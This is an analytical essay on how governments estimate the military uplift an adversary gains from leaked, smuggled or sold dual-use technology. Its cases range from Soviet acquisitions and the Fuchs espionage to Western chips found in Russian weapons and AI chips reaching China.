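# Estimating how much leaked or transferred dual-use technology adds to an adversary's military power

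## What a damage assessment tries to measure

Dual-use technology means goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses, such as fast computers, precision machine tools and the chips that run artificial intelligence. Governments restrict its export to rivals, but rivals still get some of it by stealing, smuggling or buying it. A damage assessment is a study, usually official, of what a country lost in such a leak or transfer and how much harm follows.

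Public argument over these cases tends to treat evidence that a rival obtained a technology as evidence that it made the rival stronger. A shipping record can settle where an object or a document went, but it is much harder to establish what the rival's forces can do now that they could not have done otherwise. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, who once helped develop AI weapons at the US Defense Department, said that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China, some of them going to military AI research organisations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers the same week that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them to China. Both statements could be true without showing how much, if at all, the chips strengthened the Chinese military.

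A damage assessment tries to measure marginal uplift, the military capability a rival gains from a transfer beyond what it would have achieved through its own work or other suppliers. Estimating uplift requires estimating that baseline and judging how well the rival can absorb the technology, which means turning it into something the rival can make, run and field. Absorption can fail. Merton recounts in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, and that years later many stood unused while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper.

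Even technology that works as intended may not hurt the country that lost it. Eagan (1978), in *A Decision Model for U.S. Computer Export Administration*, pointed out that better Chinese anti-tank weapons on the Soviet border might have improved American security. He added that a computer does not improve military performance if the buyer uses it for a job the buyer already does another way, such as inventory control.

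Intelligence agencies have rarely managed to measure directly how much acquired technology adds to an adversary's military power. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a panel's 1987 review of Soviet acquisitions, reported that the agencies could say with relative certainty only "on rare occasions" that Western dual-use technology had contributed substantially to Soviet military developments.

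The formal US procedure, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 732, *Damage Assessments*, requires an assessment to describe what leaked, how it leaked, which foreign parties were involved, and which security weaknesses allowed it, and to estimate the "actual or potential damage" to national security. It does not require a baseline of what the adversary could have done without the leak. That is reasonable for an agency whose main job after a leak is to fix the weakness that allowed it, but it means an assessment can meet every requirement and still leave the uplift unknown. The directive also covers only classified national intelligence, so it does not apply to smuggled commercial chips.

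The baseline matters because export controls are meant, as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1958 in a passage Merton quotes, "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs". Schelling counted among those costs any military strength that the controlling country itself loses. By this test, blocking an item that the rival would have had next month anyway achieves almost nothing, and the controlling country still bears the costs. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the 1987 panel similarly said that controls are useful to the extent that they prevent or delay the rival's military advances and save the West the expense of countering them. The damage from a leak is therefore the military advances it enables or speeds up, plus the expense of countering them.

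### How technology moves, and what moves

Technology reaches a rival through three channels. Espionage is covert activity to obtain classified information. Diversion is the illegal shipment of controlled goods to a user the authorities did not approve, often through front companies in several countries. Legal sale is open trade, usually under a licence. The Soviet Union used all three. The losses to espionage listed by the National Academies panel include look-down/shoot-down radar, which lets a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it. In 1983 a West German dealer named Richard Mueller tried to divert seven large VAX computers, which were useful for designing microelectronics. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through. The Soviets bought precision ball-bearing grinders legally.

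Senior Western intelligence officials told the panel that espionage contributed the most to Soviet military capability, followed at some distance by diversion and then by uncontrolled purchases. The panel concluded that because export controls do not stop spies, the successes of Soviet espionage could not justify tighter rules on dual-use trade. Whether a damage figure supports a particular policy therefore depends on which channel it describes.

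Legal sales also set part of the baseline for smuggled goods. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports a congressional committee's finding that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The uplift from a smuggled chip is what it adds beyond the approved chips that military users can obtain.

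What is transferred matters at least as much as the channel. A finished product, such as a computer or a missile seeker, helps its new owner for as long as it works, but is hard to copy. The National Academies panel observed that American firms setting up factories abroad needed considerable time to duplicate their own products, even with every manufacturing detail available. The panel concluded that diverting a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily.

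Keystone equipment is the exception. These machines let their owner produce many other military goods, so even a few units matter. The ball-bearing grinders are the standard example.

Know-how is skill in design and manufacturing. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which documents and samples do not convey. In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called control of design and manufacturing know-how "absolutely vital" and ranked everything else below it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) disagreed, arguing that equipment sold without any know-how still had long-term value to the Soviets, who mostly asked for hardware. The two positions are closer than they look, because much of that hardware was manufacturing, inspection and test equipment, and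 therefore largely keystone equipment.

A file that can be copied is different from all of these. Model weights, the file of learned numbers used to run an AI model, are the case that matters now. A thief can duplicate the file at almost no cost, and the owner still has the original. Stolen blueprints are also easy to copy, but somebody has to build the thing they describe. Anyone with the weights can run the model without a factory, given enough inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model.

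### Years, money and countermeasures

Analysts measure uplift in three ways. Years saved is how much sooner the rival finishes its work because of the transfer. Money saved is the research and development spending the rival avoids. Countermeasure cost is what the side that lost the technology must spend to restore its former advantage.

The same acquisition can look very different depending on the unit used to measure it. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their radar and aviation industries about five years and research effort that would have cost $55 million at 1980 prices. Five years sounds serious, but $55 million is a tiny part of a superpower's defence budget. Neither figure includes the cost to the West of coping with the improved Soviet radar.

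Estimates of money saved and years saved depend on different things. Money saved depends on how much labour the rival skipped and what that labour would have cost. Years saved depends on whether the skipped work was holding up the project, and a shortcut in research brings a weapon into service sooner only if testing and production can keep pace. The Pentagon's analysts reported that Western technology cut some Soviet research projects by two to five years, but that the basic time for fielding advanced weapons remained "about the same". The Soviets benefited by getting more sophisticated weapons and freeing resources for other projects. An estimate of "five years saved" can therefore be correct even if the weapon was deployed no earlier.

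The cost of countermeasures depends on how the side that lost the technology decides to respond. It spends nothing if it chooses not to respond, however much the rival has improved, but the figure has no obvious ceiling if it assumes that it must rebuild everything. After the sale of $17 million worth of Toshiba machine tools to the Soviet Union, there were claims of $30 billion in damage. Merton traces these claims mainly to the premise that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet.

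Eagan listed the usual ways of expressing a technological lead (time to get it, difference in performance, cost to get it, cost for others to catch up) and judged their relationship to national security unclear. One response is to tie the technology to a particular task before quantifying the lead. Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024), in *Net Technical Assessment*, propose that the Defense Department describe the technical state of the art, measure where each country stands, and then work through scenarios to see which military objectives the technology would help to achieve. This is slower than quoting a lead in years, but it connects the lead to its military use.

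### A basic formula

Years are the easiest unit to reason with, and a simple formula holds the main questions together:

expected years gained = chance the item arrives × chance the rival absorbs it × years saved if absorbed × (1 − chance the rival would have obtained an equivalent anyway)

The last factor is the baseline, which American licensing officials of the 1970s already used in a crude form. According to Klitgaard's *National Security and Export Controls* (1974), they could restrict a good if it had military uses and communist countries could neither make it nor obtain it. Wolf proposed a stricter comparison in *U.S. Technology Exchange with the Soviet Union* (1974). He argued that almost any import saves a rival some time or resources, so analysts should ask whether the gain was larger and militarily more important than what the Soviets already got through permitted trade. He doubted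 that large computers met this test, since the Soviet military could usually substitute time and labour for them, though he allowed for possible exceptions in missile defence and a few other uses.

In an invented example, an agency announces that a stolen design "saves the rival three years". The design has certainly arrived, so the first factor is 1. The rival has an even chance of absorbing it, which gives 0.5. There is a 40 percent chance that the rival would have obtained an equivalent elsewhere, which leaves 0.6. The expected gain is 1 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.9 years, under a third of the announced figure. The agency's figure is only the years-saved term, which equals the actual gain if the rival absorbs the design and would not have obtained an equivalent elsewhere. The 0.9 figure is an average of a 30 percent chance of gaining three years and a 70 percent chance of gaining nothing. A defence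 planner may sensibly prepare for the three-year case, provided everyone understands that it is the bad case.

Multiplying the factors like this assumes that the probabilities are independent, and they probably are not. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found that the Soviets benefited most from foreign technology in sectors where their own skills were already high, notably the military ones. Those are presumably also the sectors where they were most likely to develop the technology without foreign help.

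This can change the answer a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival's industry is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong industry is certain to absorb the design but had an 80 percent chance of getting an equivalent anyway. A weak industry can neither absorb the design nor get an equivalent. The averages are still 50 percent and 40 percent, but the expected gain falls to 0.5 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.3 years. If the rival instead absorbs technology well exactly where it has no alternative, multiplying the averages gives too low an estimate.

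The formula also assumes that a substitute would have arrived at the same time as the leaked item. Usually it would have arrived later, so the rival also gains the time in between. If the substitute in the original example would have arrived a year later, and the rival had the same even chance of absorbing it, the leak adds another 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 years, for a total of 1.1 years.

These chances are guesses, often poor ones, but leaving them out of an estimate amounts to assuming extreme values for them. A 1985 study for the Defense Department estimated what the Soviets would have gained from 79 exports that the United States had refused to license. The National Academies panel objected that the study's analysts had not tried to find out whether the Soviets could get the same technology by other means or exploit it. By leaving out these questions, the analysts had in effect set the formula's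 chance of a substitute at 0 and absorption at 1.

### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies, defence ministries, licensing offices, legislatures and outside scholars all produce these estimates, and most of them have some stake in the answer.

Intelligence agencies see the best evidence, but they can also have a stake in the estimate. A high figure can help an agency win money for counterintelligence, while a low one can save whoever was guarding the secret from embarrassment. Demand from senior officials matters too. Merton reports that James Noren, a former CIA economist, recalled an "enormous appetite" in Washington for material on illicit Soviet acquisitions at a time when the agency was struggling to measure them.

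A defence ministry can use a high figure to argue for tighter controls and larger budgets. The figure may also be hard to check. The National Academies panel asked the Defense Department for the data behind the 1985 estimates and did not receive them.

Licensing offices have mixed motives. Officials Eagan interviewed in 1977 described a State Department that leaned towards relaxing controls, a Defense Department that leaned against it, and a Commerce Department divided between its export-control office and its trade promoters. A low damage estimate makes a licence already granted look harmless, and sellers and buyers also want low estimates. In early 2026, according to a House committee's summary of testimony reported in The Straits Times, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for sales of the H200 chip to China. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and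 its lawyer joined a call with US agencies to present the Chinese companies' position. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

Legislators can use a high figure to press an administration they think is lax, or to defend controls they voted for. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports a congressional commission's judgement that export controls are keeping China's military behind. That is a claim about the baseline, since it compares China's position with what it would be without the controls.

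Outside scholars have less at stake in any single case and much less access to secret evidence. They have sponsors too. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the studies by Wolf and Gustafson, though both doubted the value of some of the controls.

The rival's own records are also biased. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings from stolen technology to enhance their role. Its analysts still thought the recorded totals were conservative, because they probably left out capital costs.

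## Establishing what was taken and where it went

To estimate uplift, investigators first have to list what leaked, show that the rival received it, and connect it to a particular military programme. Official US procedures are good at listing what leaked, but they do much less to establish what happened to it.

### The official procedures

Intelligence Community Directive 732 dates from June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. It requires a damage assessment whenever agencies know or suspect a leak of classified national intelligence that may harm national security. If the material came from one agency and affects no other, the head of that agency runs the assessment, so the agency that lost the material also judges how much the loss matters. When a leak affects several agencies, a senior counterintelligence official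 leads or coordinates a joint assessment.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence separates a damage assessment from an "equity review", which identifies what may have leaked, who produced it and which programmes it may affect, without any analysis. A damage assessment also has to consider how much material leaked, for how long, how likely it is to spread to other hostile countries, and where the affected systems are in their life cycle. Life cycle matters because plans for a radar about to retire are worth less to a rival than plans for one about to enter service.

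Under the directive, suspicion is enough to trigger an assessment, so analysts may have to estimate the damage before anyone knows whether a foreign government has the material.

Much militarily useful technology is unclassified and sits on contractors' computers, where a different rule applies. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's contracting regulations covers, among other things, unclassified technical information with a military or space application. The current text, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (Department of Defense, 2024), requires a contractor that discovers an intrusion to work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder compromised, report the incident within 72 hours, and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the department can ask for them. A damage assessment follows only "if DoD elects"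 to conduct one. In July the renamed Department of War (2026) suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors but kept this clause in force.

The Department of Defense's *Guidance to Stakeholders for Implementing Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement Clause 252.204-7012* (2015), written for an earlier version of the clause, explains how a damage assessment works. A damage assessment office and the office responsible for the contract first decide whether they need the data. If they do, the contractor sends copies of the compromised files or, if it cannot separate them, a bit-for-bit image of the whole drive. Engineers, scientists, intelligence staff and military operators who know the technology then review the material. The assessment office writes a classified report on the impact and an unclassified summary.

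This should produce an excellent inventory, because the experts can read the same files that the intruder could. But they cannot learn from the files whether a foreign weapons designer ever opened a copy. The clause defines "compromise" to include security violations in which disclosure "may have occurred", so a list of compromised files may include some that nobody copied.

The unclassified paperwork has also become less informative. According to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2017), the contracting officer used to receive a report of the assessment's findings, and the contractor got a copy. A 2017 revision replaced this with a report on the "actions taken to close out the cyber incident" and dropped the contractor's copy. The Department of Defense's *PGI 204.7303-4 DoD damage assessment activities* retains that wording. A contract file can now record that a case is closed without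 recording what the theft was worth to anyone, though classified reports may contain much more.

### The Farewell documents

The best evidence of what a rival received is the rival's own records. In 1981 a KGB officer codenamed Farewell gave the West detailed information on how the Soviet Union planned, organised and financed its collection of Western technology. The National Academies panel considered this an extraordinary opportunity, because earlier intelligence on Soviet intentions had been too patchy to show how well the effort worked. The Pentagon published much of the information in its 1985 white paper.

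The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which oversaw all Soviet weapons development and production, was at the centre of the system. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, designers in 12 industries sent it requests for Western documents and equipment. The VPK turned these requests into a list of requirements, allocated money for them, and divided them among the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the trade ministry and other collectors. The ministries evaluated what they received, and the VPK compiled the results in an annual report to the Soviet leadership.

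Records like these are close to ideal for assessing damage. The request identifies the industry that wanted an item and often the purpose. Later entries show whether the item arrived and what engineers did with it. In one case from the early 1980s, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine for testing computer memory chips. Soviet collectors got one, and engineers copied its design, saving several hundred person-years of work.

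Without a paper trail of this kind, analysts have to infer the connection. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) reported that Soviet intelligence was "believed" to have obtained drawings of the American C-5A transport aircraft. Its analysts also believed the drawings had contributed significantly to a similar Soviet plane. Both judgements are uncertain, and the second depends on the first.

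The white paper reported that the Soviets fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements from 1976 to 1980 and collected over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents. It also reported that more than 5,000 military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, presenting the study, told reporters that the Soviets were advancing their military programmes "by several years" and that the West was subsidising their buildup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup*.

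### Testing the Soviet figures

Soviet projects used only about half of the equipment and a fifth of the 400,000 documents, so some 320,000 documents apparently contributed nothing to those projects. The Soviets themselves rated 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements, or 175 to 350 over five years, as the most significant for military research.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the documents the Soviets collected each year were unclassified, and that at most a fifth of the unclassified ones were under proprietary, export or other government controls. By that estimate, more than 70 percent of all the documents were open material. But about 76 percent of the items that the Soviets judged most significant were probably under some form of Western control. A count of documents is therefore a poor measure of the loss, because it understates the importance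 of material the Soviets could not have read in a library.

The Pentagon's analysts wrote that "virtually every" Soviet military research project benefited. If so, the figure of 5,000 projects mainly measures how many projects the Soviet Union was running. It would have risen from over 4,000 in the late 1970s to over 5,000 in the early 1980s even if the average project had gained no more than before. It also gives a project that used one conference paper the same weight as one that copied an entire radar.

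The breakdown by type of benefit is more useful. The Los Angeles Times reported that 66 percent of the projects (3,300) had their technical level raised, 27 percent (1,350) had research stages shortened or eliminated, 5 percent (250) were new projects, and 2 percent (100) changed direction. The counts in parentheses are approximate and calculated from a total of 5,000.

"Technical level raised" could mean anything from a better alloy to a much better missile, and the published figures do not show how large the typical improvement was. Only 27 percent of the projects are recorded as saving time. Weinberger's "several years" therefore applies to a minority of projects at most, and even for those it refers to research time. The white paper also found that the basic time for fielding advanced weapons stayed about the same, which is hard to reconcile with the impression he gave.

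The smallest categories may matter more than their size suggests. The Pentagon's analysts thought that the new and redirected projects gained the most, because Western documents led Soviet engineers to ideas they had not been considering and helped them avoid dead ends. This gain is hard to estimate in years, since nobody knows when, if ever, the engineers would have had the same ideas.

The recorded savings in money are weaker evidence than the records of receipt, because machines can be counted, while a saving is an estimate of what work would have cost. Soviet managers had a reason to inflate these estimates, and the collecting agencies, whose headquarters received copies of the VPK's annual report, presumably also liked to see large numbers. The Pentagon's analysts thought that the omission of capital costs outweighed any inflation, but they published nothing that would let a reader compare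 the two errors. The department commissioned a separate cost study, also published in 1985, to get a firmer estimate.

Even at face value, the savings were smaller than the sum the Soviets set aside for purchases. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the savings recorded in 1980 at about 400 million roubles, and the VPK's annual fund for buying Western documents and equipment at about 500 million. The programme did not necessarily lose money, because the fund may not all have been spent and the savings cover only part of what the Soviets acquired. But the figures suggest that saving money was not the main point. A government that doubts that its own engineers would succeed may willingly pay more for a foreign design than the research would have cost.

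The documents on the F-18 fighter's radar are the best individual case. The Soviets used them as the technical basis for a new generation of look-down/shoot-down radars, and the white paper lists what they took: methods of component design, signal-processing algorithms, terrain-mapping functions and techniques for sharpening the radar's resolution. This is strong evidence that the Soviets received the documents and put them to military use. The claim that the documents saved five years is less secure, because it was a Soviet estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken, and Pentagon officials refused to tell reporters how they had obtained that estimate. The case is also a poor guide to what the other projects gained, because five years was the most that the white paper credited to any early-stage project, and its analysts called the case one of the most successful exploitations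 of Western technology ever.

The same documents helped the Soviets write specifications for equipment to counter the radars of the F-18 and F-14. That benefit is also hard to measure in "years saved". Soviet engineers could eventually have designed a good radar of their own, but they would not have learned from doing so how the American radars worked.

The National Academies panel found that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technologies and did not appear to be closing the gap, as it should have been if thousands of projects a year had each gained several years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense was more alarmed about microelectronics, where it thought illegally acquired equipment had helped cut the Western lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. Neither comparison shows how much the acquisitions contributed, because the Soviets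 might have fallen further behind without them.

### Parts from recovered weapons

Investigators rarely have a source like Farewell, the KGB officer who gave France documents on Soviet technology collection. More often they have the rival's hardware, which can also show where a technology went. For instance, when Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor, they named their version the KR580IK80A, keeping most of the American part number.

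The war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of such evidence. *Silicon Lifeline*, by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 modern Russian military systems, including cruise missiles and electronic warfare equipment. It found at least 450 different foreign-made components, 317 apparently from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

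According to the study's Chinese edition, RUSI's *矽生命線* (2022), the researchers inspected a large sample of the weapons and compared the parts they found with manufacturers' product descriptions and serial numbers. They could not rule out counterfeits, which are common on the grey market, but assumed that most parts were genuine. Internal Russian government assessments they had seen supported this assumption, because they stressed how heavily Russia relied on certain foreign manufacturers.

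A genuine chip inside a missile proves that the chip reached Russia and that a weapons maker used it, which few customs records can prove. It does not prove that anyone broke the law. RUSI's *Technology Controls Can Strangle Russia* reports that only about 80 of the 450 types were subject to US export controls. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes that many of the others are also found in household goods such as microwaves.

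It can also be hard to tell when a part arrived. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons recovered in wars, examined two Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles in Kyiv in December 2022 and concluded that Russia had built them within the previous two months. *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components*, by the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions and KSE Institute, cites this as evidence that the components were not from old stocks. The finding shows that the missiles were new, but Russia could have built them with chips it bought before the invasion. A production date on the chips would be better evidence.

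Ukraine's running total of foreign parts found in Russian weapons has risen because investigators have taken more weapons apart. By April 2025, its military intelligence agency had recorded 4,672 foreign parts in 164 weapons, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026) reported 5,816 parts in 202 weapons by August 2026. The average barely changed, from about 28 parts per weapon to 29, so the higher total does not show growing dependence on foreign technology.

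Counting parts also does not distinguish vital ones from trivial ones. In 2026, Ukrainian officials showed diplomats, among other items, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed to run AI software on machines such as robots. They said it came from an S-71M cruise missile. This is good evidence that at least one Jetson Orin reached a Russian missile. To estimate uplift, an analyst would also need to know what the computer did in the missile, how many Russia had, and how much worse the missile would have been with a different computer.

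Examining wreckage also misses equipment that helped make a weapon but isn't part of it, such as a machine tool or a computer in a design office. Purchasing records can fill some of this gap. Journalists at The Insider compared Russian customs data for 2024 with domestic procurement records and identified 160 Russian companies that buy Western parts and equipment for the arms industry, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers Identify 160 Companies Supplying Western Components to Russian Defense Industry*. Researchers have similarly searched Chinese procurement records for military buyers of AI chips.

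### What recovered parts leave open

A recovered part shows which component the rival chose but gives little indication of what it would have used instead. In RUSI's *'Silicon Lifeline'* (2022), co-author Gary Somerville said that Russia did not appear able to reproduce many of the critical chips at the same sophistication and scale. Much of the later evidence supports him. Russia aimed to replace 85 percent of imported military components with domestic ones by 2025, but Chatham House reported that even the Kremlin recognised this as impossible. Several attempts at reverse engineering also failed.

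But Russia did not have to make the chips itself if China would sell it alternatives. *Russia replaces US components in its attack drones with Chinese ones* (Romanenko, 2025) reported that by April 2025 the anti-jamming unit in Russia's Shahed attack drones contained almost no American components. Its main chip came from a Beijing institute. Ukrainian investigators also found a decoy drone built entirely from Chinese components, according to The War Zone's *New Russian Drone Made Completely Of Chinese Components*. *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has had relatively little difficulty adopting Chinese parts.

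Russia replaced the Dutch parts in its Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese ones that a Ukrainian official called "questionable", but some American and European parts remained, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones*. RBC-Ukraine reported that Russia still could not always get the components it needed, or get them in the quantities and at the prices it wanted. The uplift from a Western chip in one of these drones is its advantage in performance or price over its replacement, plus the benefit of having it until Russia can switch.

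Investigators can estimate some of this in advance. In CSIS's *Beyond Tracing*, Damien Spleeters describes a 2023 investigation of one of the first Shaheds built in Russia, which had a foreign satellite-navigation chip. Investigators traced how the chip had reached Russia, then worked with its manufacturer to find out how many navigation modules had entered the smuggling network. That let them estimate when Russia would run out and need a substitute. Spleeters proposes a "substitution assessment" after every such trace, listing the compatible alternatives, the engineering changes each would require, and the purchases that would reveal a switch. He intends it to help anticipate smugglers' moves, but a damage assessment needs the same information.

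## Estimating what the adversary would have achieved without it

For a single component, a list of the available substitutes gives a usable baseline. The baseline for a whole weapons programme is harder to estimate, because the rival's own scientists would have kept working without the stolen secrets, and nobody can observe what they would have produced. Analysts have tried to estimate this by reconstructing the history of one programme, asking a team to do the work without the secrets, and comparing many cases in which some countries or industries received more help than others.

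### Klaus Fuchs and the first Soviet bomb

The best-known reconstruction concerns Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the British mission to the wartime American atomic project. Fuchs gave Soviet agents data on weapons work at the Los Alamos laboratory and on gaseous diffusion, a process for enriching uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and a British court convicted him early the next year.

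Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work by one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, put the gain at 18 months or more.

That second figure covers four people, though: Fuchs, the physicists Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May, and David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos. The staff had no proof that Pontecorvo had passed on anything before he fled east in September 1950, and anything he took with him came a year too late to help with the first bomb. The 18 months also refer to the whole Soviet atomic programme, not to how much earlier the first test took place.

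The staff based their figure on how much the same information would have helped the United States. If the United States had known early in the Second World War what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945, they argued, its own project would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. They pointed out that the United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion after the war. Because of the information Fuchs gave them, the Soviets could skip the other two processes.

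This is a reasonable start, but the American experience is a poor stand-in for the Soviet one. Early in the war, American scientists did not know whether a bomb would work. After Hiroshima everyone knew, so the Soviets already had some of the knowledge that would have saved the Americans 18 months. The Americans also built their three plants roughly in parallel, which wasted money and people more than time. A poorer country might have had to try the processes one after another, and knowing which worked best would then have saved it years. The first difference makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

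Soviet participants agreed that the spies had helped. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, told a senior official that espionage had allowed his researchers "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". The letter is good evidence because Kurchatov was in a position to know, but the quoted passage contains no figure. The Stanford historian David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the project, believes that the stolen secrets saved months or even years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked under Kurchatov, estimated the saving at one or two years at most, in an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).

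These witnesses had reputations at stake. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that the project had succeeded because of their information. Angry scientists responded by publishing the secret record of their own work. They freely admitted that the intelligence had kept them from following false trails, but said it had left many questions they had to answer themselves. Since the scientists had good reason to play down the spies' contribution, their admission that it helped is probably the most reliable part of the account.

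### What held up the bomb

Even a perfect record of the design work would not settle how much sooner the bomb arrived. A country needs both a workable design and enough nuclear material, so the date of its first bomb is roughly the later of two dates:

date of first bomb = the later of (design ready, material ready)

Suppose, using invented dates, that stolen documents gave Soviet designers a workable design in January 1948, and that without them they would not have had one until January 1950. If the plutonium was ready in July 1949 either way, the documents saved two years of design work but brought the bomb forward by only six months. If the designers could have finished unaided by January 1949, the documents saved them a year and did not bring the bomb forward at all.

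Flerov stressed that the Soviets still had to make the conventional explosives, the reactors and the plutonium at home. According to the congressional staff, Fuchs's special knowledge of how to make nuclear material was about enriched uranium, but the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. May and Pontecorvo knew more about the reactors that produce plutonium. If the first bomb had to wait for plutonium, May's information may have affected the date more than his modest reputation suggests, though the staff could only guess at how he ranked against the others.

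Uranium ore was another possible limit, because reactors cannot run without it. Dean said in his 1950 interview that the Soviets were exhausting their deposits in Czechoslovakia and Germany very quickly. This suggests that ore was precious, but it is weak evidence about what delayed the Soviet bomb, because the Soviets had already tested one in 1949.

Old forecasts are also a poor baseline, because they can be wrong for reasons unrelated to espionage. In 1946, years before the Americans learned about Fuchs, the CIA estimated that the Soviets might produce a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. They did it in 1949, one to four years earlier than forecast. According to a review of Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books, many Western soldiers and politicians in 1945 regarded the Soviets as scientifically backward and expected them to need many years. An analyst who starts from that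 belief will credit espionage with whatever the Soviets did better than expected.

Historians therefore tend to give a range, such as a recent estimate cited in History Today that Fuchs saved the Soviets between six months and two years. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly Soviet designers would have worked alone, or how long they would then have waited for material. Dean, the congressional staff and Flerov gave similar figures, which is some reassurance, but all of these are informed guesses about something that did not happen, and they don't all cover the same spies.

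Agreeing on the time saved also doesn't settle how much harm it did. The History Today reviewer thought a gain of this size was insignificant in a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. The congressional staff, writing during the Korean War, thought it greatly increased the Soviet ability to launch an atomic attack if war came. Both views are compatible with a saving of 18 months, because an early bomb matters much more if war breaks out during those months.

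### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to measure a baseline directly in the Nth Country Experiment. Analysts at the time used "Nth country" for whichever state might get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory asked two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) published the project's surviving records.

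The target was a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would give a small country real weight in its foreign relations. The physicists had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the laboratory worried that they might learn from an expert's raised eyebrows when they were on the right track. They still received security clearances, because American law treats any new weapon design as secret from the moment someone writes it down.

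They finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory assessed it in a "hypothetical test" the following April. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced Livermore weapons designer, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The State Department's internal notice described the result as a workable design. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the official record includes a technical critique by two reviewers, but heavy redactions make it hard to tell what they objected to.

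Taken at face value, this is a much better baseline than a historian's guess. It indicates that by the mid-1960s a stolen design for a simple fission weapon would have saved a capable country at most a few years of work by a few people. The same design was probably worth more in 1945. Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb could work and had two decades of newer research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors to draw on, advantages the wartime scientists lacked. A secret loses value as more of the relevant research is published, so a damage assessment has to use the literature that was available at the time of the leak.

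The result's relevance to other countries depends partly on who took part. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore hired selectively, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use a good technical library and the laboratory's computers. A country with weaker scientists might have taken far longer or failed, while one that could assign 30 good people might have been quicker.

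The isolation was not perfect either. The physicists' report has a section on possible security leaks they came across at the laboratory and in published work. The censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them helped. On the other hand, the team chose the harder of two basic approaches, partly because they found it more interesting. The reviewers called this a logical choice for a scientist, but said a government might care more about quick results. The experiment may therefore overstate how long a government in a hurry would need.

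The experiment's biggest gap is that it stopped at the design. The physicists never had to make nuclear material, build a device or test one, and their report assumed that the country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. An appendix identified plutonium production as the main expense, at about $60 million for the plant and $10 million a year to run it, including the pay of several hundred people. The design work, at three person-years, was tiny by comparison. Frank also thought that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding than to hand over blueprints, which is the problem of tacit knowledge.

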